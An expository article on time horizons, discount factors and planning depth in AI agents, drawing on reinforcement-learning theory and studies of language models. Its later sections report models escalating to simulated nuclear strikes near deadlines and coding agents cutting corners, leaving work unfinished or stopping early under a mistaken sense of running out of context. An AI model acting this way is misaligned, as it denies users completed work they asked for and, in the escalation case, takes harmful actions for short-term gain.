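# Time horizons and discounting in the decision-making of AI agents

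## Time horizon, discount rate and planning depth

An artificial agent, such as a chess program or a language model that spends a day repairing software, repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them. Many consequences of its actions arrive later, so its choices depend on three settings that govern how it treats the future. The *time horizon* is the future moment after which results no longer count for the agent. The *discount rate* is how quickly a result loses weight as its delay increases. Researchers usually express it through the *discount factor*, written γ (gamma), a number from 0 to 1 that multiplies a result's weight once for each step of delay. The *planning depth* is the number of future steps the agent computes before it acts.

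The subject raises three questions. The first is how the time horizon, discount rate and planning depth each affect an agent's choices. The second is what an agent should do when nobody has given it an end point or a discount rate, since the total it is supposed to maximise may then be infinite whatever it does. The third is how real models behave, since people have to test a language model to find out how patient it is.

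### The agent and its rewards

The standard description of an agent comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. At each step, the agent is in some *state*, the situation it faces, and picks one of the *actions* open to it. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a *reward*, a number that scores that one step.

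*Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, describes an agent that takes action 2 in state 65, receives a reward of 7 and lands in state 15. There it takes action 1, which brings a reward of -4 and returns it to state 65. It takes action 2 again, but this time it receives 5 and lands in state 44. The same action in the same state had a different result because the environment is partly random, so the agent can only aim to do well on average.

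A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action for every situation it might meet. Kaelbling and colleagues use a rule that maps states to actions. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, use a more general rule that maps histories to actions, so the agent can respond to everything it has done, seen and received so far. This matters when the latest observation leaves out something important.

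The *return* is the total of the rewards an agent receives, possibly discounted. In the little episode above the plain return is 7 − 4 + 5 = 8. With γ = 0.9 the second reward keeps nine tenths of its weight and the third keeps 0.81 of it, so the return is 7 − 3.6 + 4.05 = 7.45. The agent's job is to find the policy π with the highest expected return from its starting state s:

V(π, s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γᵀr_T ]

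Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. T is the time horizon, and E is the average over all possible random outcomes, weighted by their probability. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as a plain sum of rewards up to T, which is the formula with γ set to 1. Kaelbling and colleagues also describe the version with no final step and γ below 1, which they say is popular largely because it is easier to handle mathematically.

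Lattimore and Hutter treat the horizon and the discount factor as two ways of weighting future rewards. A horizon gives every reward a weight of 1 up to the cut-off and 0 after it. A discount factor gives weights that shrink by the same proportion at every step and never reach zero. Any rule that assigns such weights is a *discount function*. The weights are part of the agent's goal because they determine which of two reward streams is better, regardless of how the agent pursues it.

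Planning depth appears nowhere in the formula.

### One now or ten later

Suppose an agent can either take a reward of 1 now or wait 20 steps for a reward of 10, with no other rewards in the meantime. The following three agents all take the 1.

One agent has a time horizon of 15 steps. A reward of 10 arrives five steps after that horizon, so the agent values it at 0 and chooses the earlier reward of 1. It would make the same choice if the later reward were ten million.

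Another has no horizon, but it discounts. To this agent the later reward is worth 10 × γ²⁰ today, and that exceeds 1 only when γ is above the twentieth root of one tenth, about 0.89. At γ = 0.90 the 10 is worth 1.22 and the agent waits. At γ = 0.88 it is worth 0.78 and the agent takes the 1. (How anyone arrives at a value for γ is a separate matter.)

The last agent counts every reward in full, however distant, but it searches only 15 steps ahead. It finds the reward of 1 but stops searching before it reaches the reward of 10, and it has no estimate of what lies further on. It therefore takes the 1, even though it values the 10 much more.

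The choice alone doesn't show which of these agents made it, so an observer has to change the problem and see how the choice changes. In the table, the discounting agent has a γ of 0.8, and there is no limit on how far ahead it or the short-horizon agent can compute.

| Change to the problem | Horizon of 15 steps | γ = 0.8 | Planning depth of 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | takes the 1 | takes the 1 | takes the 1 |
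| The later reward is 1,000 | takes the 1 | waits (worth 11.5 today) | takes the 1 |
| The 10 arrives after 14 steps | waits | takes the 1 (the 10 is worth 0.44) | waits |
| The agent can search 30 steps ahead | takes the 1 | takes the 1 | waits |

Making the later reward large enough distinguishes the discounting agent from the other two. Those two choose the same way however the rewards in this choice are rearranged, and they differ only when the agent gets more computation.

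This may be why people so often confuse the two. Lattimore and Hutter, for example, discuss game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth as agents that care only about the next so many steps. That is a fair description of the programs' choices, but a chess program's goal is to win, however many moves it takes. If it searches 15 moves ahead and chooses a move that leads to its being checkmated on the twentieth, it has made a mistake by the standard of its own goal. An agent with a 15-step horizon that passes up the 10 has made no mistake. The horizon and the discount factor concern what the agent values, and planning depth concerns how well it works out how to get it.

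Faster hardware can turn the shallow planner into an agent that waits, without changing its goal, but it does not change the other two agents. Anyone relying on an agent to ignore the distant future therefore needs to know why it does so.

Real agents can have all three limits at once, and the tightest one determines what they choose. With γ = 0.95, the 10 is worth about 3.6 today, so an agent with no other limit would wait for it. If its planning depth were 10 steps, it would take the 1 instead. Raising γ to 0.99 wouldn't change that, and an engineer who tried it might wrongly conclude that the discount factor doesn't matter.

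The horizon and discount rate matter just as much when rewards come as a stream. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an agent that chooses once among three routes. After a delay, the routes yield steady rewards of 2, 10 and 11 per step respectively, with the larger rewards starting later. An agent that counts only five steps gets totals of 6, 0 and 0, so it should take the first route. With no horizon and γ = 0.9, the routes are worth 16.2, 59.0 and 58.5, so the second wins narrowly. If γ drops to 0.2, the first is best again. An agent that maximizes its long-run average reward per step should take the third. Because the best route depends on how the agent counts future rewards, Kaelbling and colleagues advise choosing that method with care.

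### Kinds of planner

*Agent Design Space*, a section of an AI textbook, sorts agents by how far ahead they plan.

A *greedy* or *myopic* planner looks a single step ahead. A driver who takes the emptiest-looking road at each junction is planning greedily and may end up far from home. Setting γ to 0 produces the same behaviour, because every reward after the immediate one then has zero weight.

A *finite-horizon* planner looks ahead a fixed number of stages. The textbook's case is a doctor who has time for one test before treating a patient. There are two stages to think about, the test and the treatment, and the doctor chooses the test with the treatment in mind. (The greedy planner is the shortest version of this, with one stage.)

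An *indefinite-horizon* planner also looks ahead a finite number of stages, but it doesn't know beforehand how many. For example, a traveller trying to reach a town may need forty steps or four hundred. The plan covers all the steps to the town, but nothing the traveller will do after getting there.

An *infinite-horizon* planner plans as if its task has no end. The balance controller in a legged robot works this way. It cannot stop once the robot is stable, because the robot would fall over.

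Animals and people don't fit neatly into one class. A dog that hears its name runs for a treat it will get seconds later, so it isn't greedy, but it probably does nothing for a treat three months away. People work now for a holiday next year. A machine may also have no single horizon, because it can combine several kinds of planning. In the textbook's delivery robot, the module for balance and safety may have an infinite horizon, bringing somebody a coffee is an indefinite-horizon problem, and planning the next few hours is a finite-horizon one.

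The textbook treats limited computing power as a separate matter. A delivery robot that meets a person in a corridor may have to act before it has found the best way round. This lack of time is a reason to search less deeply, however much the robot values the rest of its route.

An *episode* is a finite stretch of training or operation over which the agent's rewards add up, such as a game of chess or one trip through a maze. When an episode ends, the environment returns to a starting position and the next one begins, regardless of how the last one went. Episodes can vary in length, and the agent need not know the length in advance.

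Other tasks, such as keeping a chemical plant at the right temperature, have no natural breaks. Sometimes the designer decides whether to impose an end. For example, an agent balancing a pole on a moving cart might receive a reward of 1 for every step on which the pole stays up. If each attempt is an episode, the return is the number of steps until the pole falls. If a perfect balancer never lets it fall, the sum grows without limit, and the designer needs a discount factor or some other way to measure performance.

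An agent's time horizon is how far into the future outcomes count for it, while the end of an episode is set by the people who design its training or operation. The two often coincide, but a system could in principle give weight to events after its episode ends. Whether a trained system does so is an empirical question that the length of the episode alone doesn't settle.

### The other "time horizon"

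The phrase "time horizon" also has a quite different meaning, which is common in news about AI. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, publishes a capability measure called the *task-completion time horizon*. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, mostly by paying skilled people to do it. It then runs the model on the same tasks, which come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Finally, it fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

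The scores have risen quickly. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

A week-long time horizon doesn't mean that these models care about results a week away, firstly because the week is how long the task would take a human. METR notes that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, and describes the time horizon as a measure of difficulty. Human time is also an uneven scale of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving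 from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

The scores also vary with the type of work, and differences in patience are unlikely to explain why. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reported that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and research tasks, and gave poor perception as one reason. The same note put Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Patience also doesn't guarantee a long time horizon, since an agent that weighs all future rewards equally will still fail a five-minute programming task if it can't program.

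A model that completes long tasks, where many early steps are rewarded only at the end, may need to give the end some weight, but that weight can be very small. Suppose the agent with γ = 0.8 from the earlier example can no longer take 1 now, so it can either work towards the 10 for 20 steps or get nothing. The 10 is worth only about 0.12 to it today, but that is more than nothing, so it does the work. A capability test resembles this version of the problem, since it sets the model a task and checks whether the model completes it. The test can't show how patient the model is unless the model could have had something smaller sooner.

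## How a known end point changes what an agent does

When an agent's time horizon is a fixed date, the agent has less time left after every step. If it knows the date, it can have good reason to act differently near the end than at the start, even if its goal and surroundings stay the same. The standard way to find its best behaviour is *backward induction*, which starts with the last step and works back to the present.

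### Working back from the last step

Suppose an agent runs a workshop for four steps, with output starting at 1. At each step the agent can sell, for a reward equal to the current output, or upgrade, which brings no reward but raises the output by 2 for all later steps. The agent doesn't discount, and nothing after the fourth step counts.

On the last step an upgrade has no time to pay off, so the agent should sell, whatever the output.

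With two steps left, the agent should upgrade if the output is 1, because upgrading and then selling brings 3, while selling twice brings 2. If the output is 3, the agent should sell, because selling twice brings 6 and upgrading first brings only 5.

With three steps left, the agent can reuse these results instead of checking every possible sequence. At an output of 3, selling brings 3 now and leaves a position worth 6, for a total of 9. Upgrading brings nothing now but leaves an output of 5 with two steps to go, which is worth 10, so the agent should upgrade.

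The same calculation for the first step completes the table. The number after each action is the most the agent can still earn, and a dash marks a position it cannot reach.

| Steps left | Output 1 | Output 3 | Output 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | upgrade (10) | – | – |
| 3 | upgrade (6) | upgrade (10) | – |
| 2 | upgrade (3) | sell (6) | sell (10) |
| 1 | sell (1) | sell (3) | sell (5) |

The best plan is to upgrade twice and then sell twice. In general, if Vₙ(s) is the most an agent can earn from state s with n steps left, then

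Vₙ(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + Vₙ₋₁(s′) ], with V₀ = 0

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward and s′ is the state that follows. If the outcome is partly random, the agent averages over the possible next states.

The table shows an *end effect*: investment stops as the end approaches. It also shows that the output alone doesn't settle what to do. At an output of 3, the agent should upgrade with three steps left and sell with two, so its policy has to take account of the time as well as the state. (An agent with a receding horizon, which always lies the same number of steps ahead, never reaches this final phase.)

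### Agents that cannot see the clock

Now suppose that half of the workshop's runs last three steps and half last four, and that the agent can't tell which kind it is in. After the first upgrade, it has an output of 3. Upgrading again earns 10 in the long runs and 5 in the short ones, while selling from then on earns 9 in the long runs and 6 in the short ones, so both choices average 7.5. An agent that knows how many steps remain can upgrade again in the long runs and sell in the short ones, for an average of 8, which the other agent can't reach however long it trains.

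Control theorists had long known this, but Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, found that reinforcement learning researchers had largely overlooked it. Popular test tasks stopped after a fixed number of steps without showing the agent how many remained. Pardo and colleagues argued that if the limit is a real part of the task, the remaining time is part of the state and the agent needs to observe it. (If the limit never varies, an agent that counts its own steps can work it out.)

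In a simple example, an agent can stay in a safe place or jump into a trap. Jumping brings a reward of 1, but every later step in the trap brings a reward of −1. The best policy is to wait until the final step and then jump. An agent that can see how much time is left can learn this policy, while an agent that can't does best by staying put.

In another task, a car is stuck in a queue nine places from its exit and gets a reward only if it reaches the exit in time. Staying in the queue moves it forward with a probability of 50%. Overtaking moves it forward with a probability of 80% but carries a 10% risk of a crash that ends the run. Backward induction shows that a car one place from the exit should overtake if it has one time step left, since that gives it an 80% chance of success instead of 50%. With two steps left, it should wait first and overtake only if necessary, which succeeds 90%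 of the time, compared with 88% for overtaking straight away. Pardo and colleagues found that an agent that could see the time remaining learned to adjust its risks in this way, while agents that couldn't settled on various fixed mixtures of waiting and overtaking.

Researchers trained a simulated hopping robot to travel as far as possible in a limited time. When it could observe the time remaining, it learned to throw itself forward at the end and fall over, which gained some extra distance.

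That is a good policy only if nothing after the limit matters. Engineers often impose time limits just to give an agent varied practice. For those cases, Pardo and colleagues had the learning algorithm add an estimate of the rewards that would have followed the time limit, instead of treating them as zero. A hopper trained this way in episodes of 200 steps went on to hop for at least a million steps. Short training episodes therefore don't necessarily produce an agent that acts as if nothing matters after the episode ends.

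### Cooperation with a last round

End effects can be more damaging when agents deal with each other. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. This table gives the first player's rewards, and the second player's are the same with the roles swapped.

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
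| Defect | 5 | 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the payoff of 3 each from cooperating to the 1 each from defecting. Repeating the game can make cooperation worthwhile, because a player who defects in one round risks retaliation in the next.

A known last round removes the reason to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both players know there will be exactly 100 rounds. No rounds follow round 100, so both defect in it. Since nothing they do in round 99 can change that, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99 either. The same argument applies to round 98 and every earlier round. Two players who reason like this, and expect each other to, earn 100 each instead of the 300 each they would earn by always cooperating.

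Cooperation can survive if the players don't know which round is the last. Let δ (delta) be the probability that another round follows the present one. The second round then takes place with probability δ, the third with probability δ², and so on. Two players who always cooperate can each expect

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1−δ)

Suppose each player uses a strategy called Grim Trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then defects for the rest of the game. A player who defects against it gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + δ/(1−δ). Cooperating is at least as good if

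3/(1−δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1−δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 1/2. No strategy can sustain constant cooperation below that value, because Grim Trigger already limits a defector to 1 per round, and a player can always get that much by defecting. Gentler strategies need a longer expected future. Tit for Tat, which copies the other player's previous move, needs a δ of at least 2/3 with these rewards.

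In these sums, δ plays the same role as the discount factor γ in the formula for the return. A player who values all rounds equally but expects a 10% chance that the game ends after each one acts like a player with γ = 0.9 in a game that never ends. If the player also discounts future rounds, the two factors multiply. With γ = 0.6 and δ = 0.8, the product is 0.48, which is just too low for cooperation.

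Passing the threshold makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If both players always defect, neither can gain by switching alone, however large δ is.

### Language models in games that may end

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with this reward table and varied the probability that a match would end after each round. Most tournaments had 24 players: two copies each of ten hand-written strategies and two language models. Every player played every other in each of five phases, and strategies that scored well got more copies in the next phase. The prompt gave the models the rewards, the history of the match and the probability of its ending. Matches also had a limit of 30 rounds, which Payne and Alloui-Cros don't list among the prompt's contents.

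The ending probabilities were 10%, 25% and 75%, so δ was 0.9, 0.75 and 0.25. The first two values of δ are high enough to sustain cooperation, and the last is far too low. The table shows how often the two more advanced models cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | δ | Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash | OpenAI's GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
| 25% | 0.75 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
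| 75% | 0.25 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

Gemini's behaviour fits the theory well. In the 75% tournament, its copies increased from 2 to 16, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase.

GPT-4o mini cooperated more when matches were shorter, the opposite of what theory predicts. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe it as collapsing into unconditional cooperation, but part of the rise may come from the shorter matches themselves. The model usually retaliated after the other player defected, and a match of one or two rounds leaves little chance to do so. Still, a player that followed the theory would have defected from the start. In one explanation of its moves, the model noted the 75% chance that the game would end and cooperated anyway, because this "could foster trust".

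Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so small differences, such as 87.6% versus 87.1%, mean little. Gemini's fall to 2.2% is much too large to dismiss.

### Nuclear crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models (GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4) play national leaders in a simulated nuclear crisis. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and secretly chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Of the 21 games, 12 had an explicit deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

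| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

A deadline changed GPT-5.2's behavior more than any other model's. Payne scored actions on a scale, with 125 for nuclear threats and posturing, 450 for using tactical nuclear weapons, and 1,000 for a full nuclear exchange. The models saw descriptions of the actions but not the scores. GPT-5.2's highest score in each game had a median of 175 without a deadline and 900 with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of the open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Claude's median was around 850 in both kinds of game.

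Half of the games with deadlines ended within two turns of the deadline. In one 12-turn game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns before launching a nuclear campaign, which it justified partly by the need to "force a halt before Turn 20". The simulation occasionally replaced an action with a more extreme one to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 reached full nuclear war (1,000) twice, both times because an accident raised its choice, once from 725 and once from 950.

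Escalating at the last moment makes sense in such a game because a side that would otherwise lose at the deadline has little to gain from restraint, and retaliation after the deadline can't affect the result. The opponents wrongly assumed that behaviour from the middle of the game would continue to the end.

The evidence that the deadline caused the change is weaker than the size of the change suggests. GPT-5.2 played only four games without a deadline. The games with deadlines also used particular scenarios, such as a fight for a regime's survival, so different stakes may explain part of the effect. Payne acknowledges that the design can't fully separate the effects of deadlines and stakes, but thinks time pressure is the more likely cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would be a better test. Either way, Payne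 is right that a model that looks restrained in open-ended tests also needs testing with a deadline.

### Coding agents near their token limit

A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called *tokens*. Its *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. For an agent on a long job, filling the window can end the session, so the limit may act as a deadline even when nobody has set one.

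Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025), about adapting its coding agent to a new model, reports that the model tracked its own context window. Near the limit, it summarised its progress and settled on fixes more quickly. It also took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of room, even if it had plenty. Its estimates of the remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low.

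Developers call this "context anxiety", but an agent that underestimates how long it has left would also behave this way. If the workshop agent has three steps left and thinks it has two, it will sell when it should upgrade. Cognition's fix supports this reading. The company switched on a window of a million tokens but let the agent use only 200,000. The agent then behaved normally, although the real limit was no further away.

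Anthropic reported the same problem with Sonnet 4.5 in an engineering post about long-running coding agents. Summarising the conversation so that the same agent could continue with a shorter history wasn't enough. Engineers had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with a handover note. A later model, Opus 4.5, largely lacked the behaviour, so they could drop the resets. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses the episode to show how quickly assumptions about a model's weaknesses go out of date.

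The behaviour has become rarer but hasn't disappeared. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that in very long sessions the model may occasionally suggest a new session or trim its own work, most often when the surrounding software shows it a countdown of remaining tokens. Anthropic recommends hiding the countdown or telling the model that it has ample room. By contrast, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* lists only Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 as models that track their remaining context themselves.

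Some early stopping has other causes. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes turns that end because the model announces its next step without taking it, or asks permission for work the user has already requested. The guide's suggested instruction includes a warning against stopping just because a session is long, but most of it addresses these other behaviors.

Anthropic also shows models a countdown on purpose. Its *Task budgets* describes a feature that gives a model an advisory number of tokens for a whole job and a running count of how many remain, so that the model can prioritise and finish in good order. Sonnet 4.5's problem was that it reacted to an end that didn't exist. When the budget is real, an accurate countdown is useful, because an agent that ignores it may run out of tokens halfway through a repair.

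### Planning, imitation or training

A model that changes its behaviour near an end may be working out the consequences, or it may be repeating what people write about deadlines. Its training text contains many accounts of last-minute gambles and textbook discussions of the prisoner's dilemma. Payne notes that some of Gemini's remarks about the value of seeming unpredictable could have come from the nuclear strategist Thomas Schelling.

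Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that the models were reasoning. The models couldn't simply look up a winning strategy, because the endings were random and the opponents unfamiliar, and their explanations often mentioned how long the game might last. In a sample from the 25% tournaments, Gemini cooperated less often when its explanation mentioned the possible end (62.5% of moves) than when it didn't (81.6%).

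This shows that the models responded to the ending probability, but they could have done this with little calculation. "Defect when the game is nearly over" is a textbook rule, and following it would produce Gemini's result in the 75% tournament. One of Gemini's explanations cited a 25% chance of ending as a reason to maximise short-term points. That chance alone doesn't justify defecting, because with these rewards it still leaves δ well above the threshold for cooperation.

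Training could also explain the behaviour. Pardo's hopper learned its final dive through trial and error, without imitating anyone or planning ahead when it jumped. A language model trained on tasks with a hard token limit could learn to finish early in the same way. Cognition suspected something like this because Sonnet 4.5 ran many operations in parallel early in its context window and became more cautious near the limit. Training on such tasks would also help explain why the behaviour differs so much between models that learned from much the same human writing.

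Changing the rewards could help show whether a model is calculating or following a learned rule. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator were 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold for δ would fall from 1/2 to 1/5. Cooperating would then be the better choice against an opponent known to play Tit for Tat, even with a 75% chance that the game ends after each round. A model that works out the consequences should cooperate in the new game and defect in the old one, while a model that follows the rule about short games should defect in both. Payne and Alloui-Cros used the same rewards throughout, so their tournaments can't show which a model would do.

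## What the discount rate does to an agent's choices

An agent with a constant discount factor γ gives a reward ten steps away the weight γ¹⁰, whether it has just started or has been running for a year. So its behaviour doesn't change as time passes, as it would with a deadline. The discount factor affects its choices by setting how quickly the weights 1, γ, γ², … shrink.

### How far the weights reach

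Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever. Its return is S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. Multiplying S by γ gives the same sum without its first term, so S − γS = 1 and

S = 1/(1−γ)

With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, an endless stream of rewards of 1 per step is worth 100, the same as 100 steps without discounting. This number of steps is the *effective horizon*, the time scale on which discounted rewards still matter.

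Another way to describe the same weights is to ask when half of the total has been used up. The first h steps carry a share of 1 − γʰ. Setting this to one half gives γʰ = 1/2, so

h = ln 2 / ln(1/γ)

The same method works for any other share, and the last column of the table uses it for 99%.

| γ | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Steps that carry half the weight | Steps that carry 99% of the weight |
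|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 13.5 | 90 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 458 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

More than a third of the weight lies beyond the effective horizon, so the horizon isn't a cut-off. Hutter (2006) remarks in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead. (The paper uses "effective horizon" for the half-weight figure.) That is a fair rule of thumb when all the rewards are of similar size. But the same agent will pass up a reward of 1 now for a reward 100 steps away if the later one is larger than about 169.

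When γ is close to 1, small changes to it can have large effects. Pitis (2019) points out in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* that raising γ from 0.990 to 0.991 makes a constant, endless stream of rewards over 10% more valuable. The effective horizon in seconds also depends on the length of each step. A robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of ten seconds. Doubling the rate without changing γ shortens the horizon to five seconds. Keeping it at ten would require a γ of about 0.995.

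### Reasons to discount

The simplest reason for an agent to discount future rewards is that it prefers earlier ones. Economists usually take this view of people. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), they treat the discount factor as part of a person's preferences, and Tjalling Koopmans derived a single constant factor in 1960 from two main assumptions: people prefer to get the same reward sooner, and their preferences depend on the delays between rewards, not on calendar dates.

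An agent can also discount future rewards because it might not survive to receive them. A constant chance of ending after each step works like a discount factor, as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) equates a γ of 0.95 with an average of 19 further periods of life. If the chance of ending falls from 5% to 1% per step, an agent that discounts for this reason should raise its γ from 0.95 to 0.99, while one that discounts only out of impatience has no reason to change it.

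The risk of death explains only a small part of the impatience that researchers observe in living things. In *Why wait?*, a comparison of discounting across biology, economics and machine learning, Tannira and Bettencourt (2026) report that discount rates measured in people and animals are 10 to 100 times higher than mortality alone predicts.

Interest is another reason to discount later rewards. If an agent can invest 1 today and have 1.05 at the next step, then 1 at the next step is worth only 1/1.05, or about 0.95, today. This too is a fact about the agent's circumstances. It applies only to rewards the agent can invest, such as money, and not to points in a video game.

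The remaining reasons for discounting are that it makes the problem easier to solve. An endless sum of rewards may be infinite, but if no reward exceeds 1 and γ is below 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1−γ). Discounting also speeds up a standard method that starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly corrects each guess using the states that follow. Each round multiplies the largest error by γ or less, so cutting the error to a hundredth takes at most 44 rounds with γ = 0.9 but can take 4,603 with γ = 0.999.

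In systems that learn with neural networks, a lower γ also tends to make training more stable. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that γ should ideally come from the task, but that lowering it generally gives steadier results, even when the task has no discounting.

Agents without neural networks show a similar effect. In *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026) had simple learning agents collect 40 items scattered over a grid within 5,000 steps. The score was the number of items collected, regardless of when. The agents scored best with effective horizons of 16 and 32 steps, even though γ = 1 matches the score exactly.

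Of the reasons for discounting, impatience concerns the agent's values, survival and interest concern its circumstances, and finite sums and easier learning make the problem easier to solve. An observer can't tell from the agent's behaviour which reason its designer had. An engineer who lowers the discount factor γ only to stabilise training still gets an agent that has learned to act as if later rewards were worth less.

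### More patience, different choices

Tannira and Bettencourt reduce many timing decisions to the rule that an agent should wait as long as the reward grows faster than discounting shrinks it. Suppose a reward starts at 0 and grows by 1 every step until the agent collects it. Waiting from step t to step t + 1 is better if γ(t + 1) is greater than t, which is true until t reaches γ/(1−γ). The best time to collect is therefore close to the effective horizon. An agent with γ = 0.95 does equally well collecting after 19 or 20 steps, and one with γ = 0.99 after 99 or 100.

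Raising γ can push an agent away from the option that takes longer. In an example from Samiei and colleagues, an agent can go left and receive 10 at once, or go right and receive 0, then 50, then −50. Going right is worth 50γ − 50γ², which is more than 10 only when γ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Raising γ above that range makes the agent go left again.

| γ | Left | Right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
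| 0.2 | 10 | 8 | left |
| 0.5 | 10 | 12.5 | right |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.5 | left |

A very impatient agent goes left because it doesn't care enough about the 50. A moderately patient one goes for the 50 and largely ignores the loss that follows. A very patient one gives the loss nearly its full weight and goes left again. The choice changes at γ = 0.28 and γ = 0.72.

The result depends on the agent being unable to leave after it collects the 50. If it could leave, going right would be worth 50γ, and every agent with γ above 0.2 would choose it. Quah and Strulovici (2013), in *Discounting, Values, and Decisions*, show that this freedom to leave normally makes the effect of patience predictable. They consider an agent that runs a project with uncertain gains and losses and chooses only when to stop. If it can stop at any time without penalty, a more patient agent stops no earlier than a less patient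 one. For example, a patient job-seeker searches longer, and patient shareholders keep a struggling firm going longer before they let it default.

Quah and Strulovici also describe cases in which the more patient agent stops earlier. One is a chore that gets worse with delay. Suppose the agent must finish the chore within five steps, and the penalty for doing it is 10 today and rises by 1 with each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the penalty for waiting until the last step is 15 × 0.9⁵, or 8.9 in today's terms, so the agent waits. With γ = 0.95, it is 11.6, so the agent does the chore immediately. The economist Amartya Sen pointed out that, by the same logic, a more patient polluter may stop polluting sooner.

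In another case, the agent controls its speed as well as its stopping time. Quah and Strulovici imagine an agent moving along a line from 0 to 10. The stretch from 1 to 10 brings large rewards, and going past 10 brings heavy losses, so every agent stops at 10. From 0 to 1, moving slowly brings a small reward and moving at double speed brings a small loss. A very impatient agent starts slowly because the large rewards are too far away to matter to it. A more patient agent starts at double speed to reach them earlier, so it also reaches 10 and stops sooner.

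The more patient agent in this example must still discount. An agent that didn't discount would gain nothing by reaching the same large rewards earlier, so it would move slowly and collect the small rewards on the way. As in the fork example, agents at the two extremes can behave alike while those in between behave differently. Lowering an agent's γ is therefore an unreliable way to make it stop sooner, unless the designer knows what the agent loses by stopping and what else it can control.

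### Whether rationality requires a constant γ

A constant γ is convenient, but a rational agent might have preferences that no constant γ can describe. Pitis gives an example in which an agent walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. Its designer assigns a *utility*, a number that says how good a whole plan is, to each of these plans:

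| Plan | Utility |
|---|---|
| Stay on the low path | 100 |
| Stay on the middle path | 0 |
| Stay on the high path | 50 |
| Start in the middle and jump down at once | 80 |
| Start in the middle, walk one step, then jump down | 70 |
| Start high and jump down twice | 70 |
| Start high, walk one step, then jump down twice | 60 |

With a constant γ, the reward for one step along the middle path must be 70 − 80γ, because adding that step to the start of a plan worth 80 gives a plan worth 70. The reward for a step along the high path must likewise be 60 − 70γ. The middle step's reward is larger by 10 − 10γ, which is positive for every γ below 1. Staying in the middle forever should therefore be worth more than staying high forever, but the designer valued staying in the middle at 0 and staying high at 50.

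Pitis sets out seven axioms to find out whether such preferences are irrational. The axioms apply to *prospects*, which pair a starting state with a policy to follow from there, and to gambles between prospects.

- **Asymmetry:** an agent that prefers A to B doesn't also prefer B to A.
- **Negative transitivity:** an agent that doesn't prefer A to B, or B to C, doesn't prefer A to C.
- **Independence:** an agent that prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B in its place.
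- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and some other is worse.
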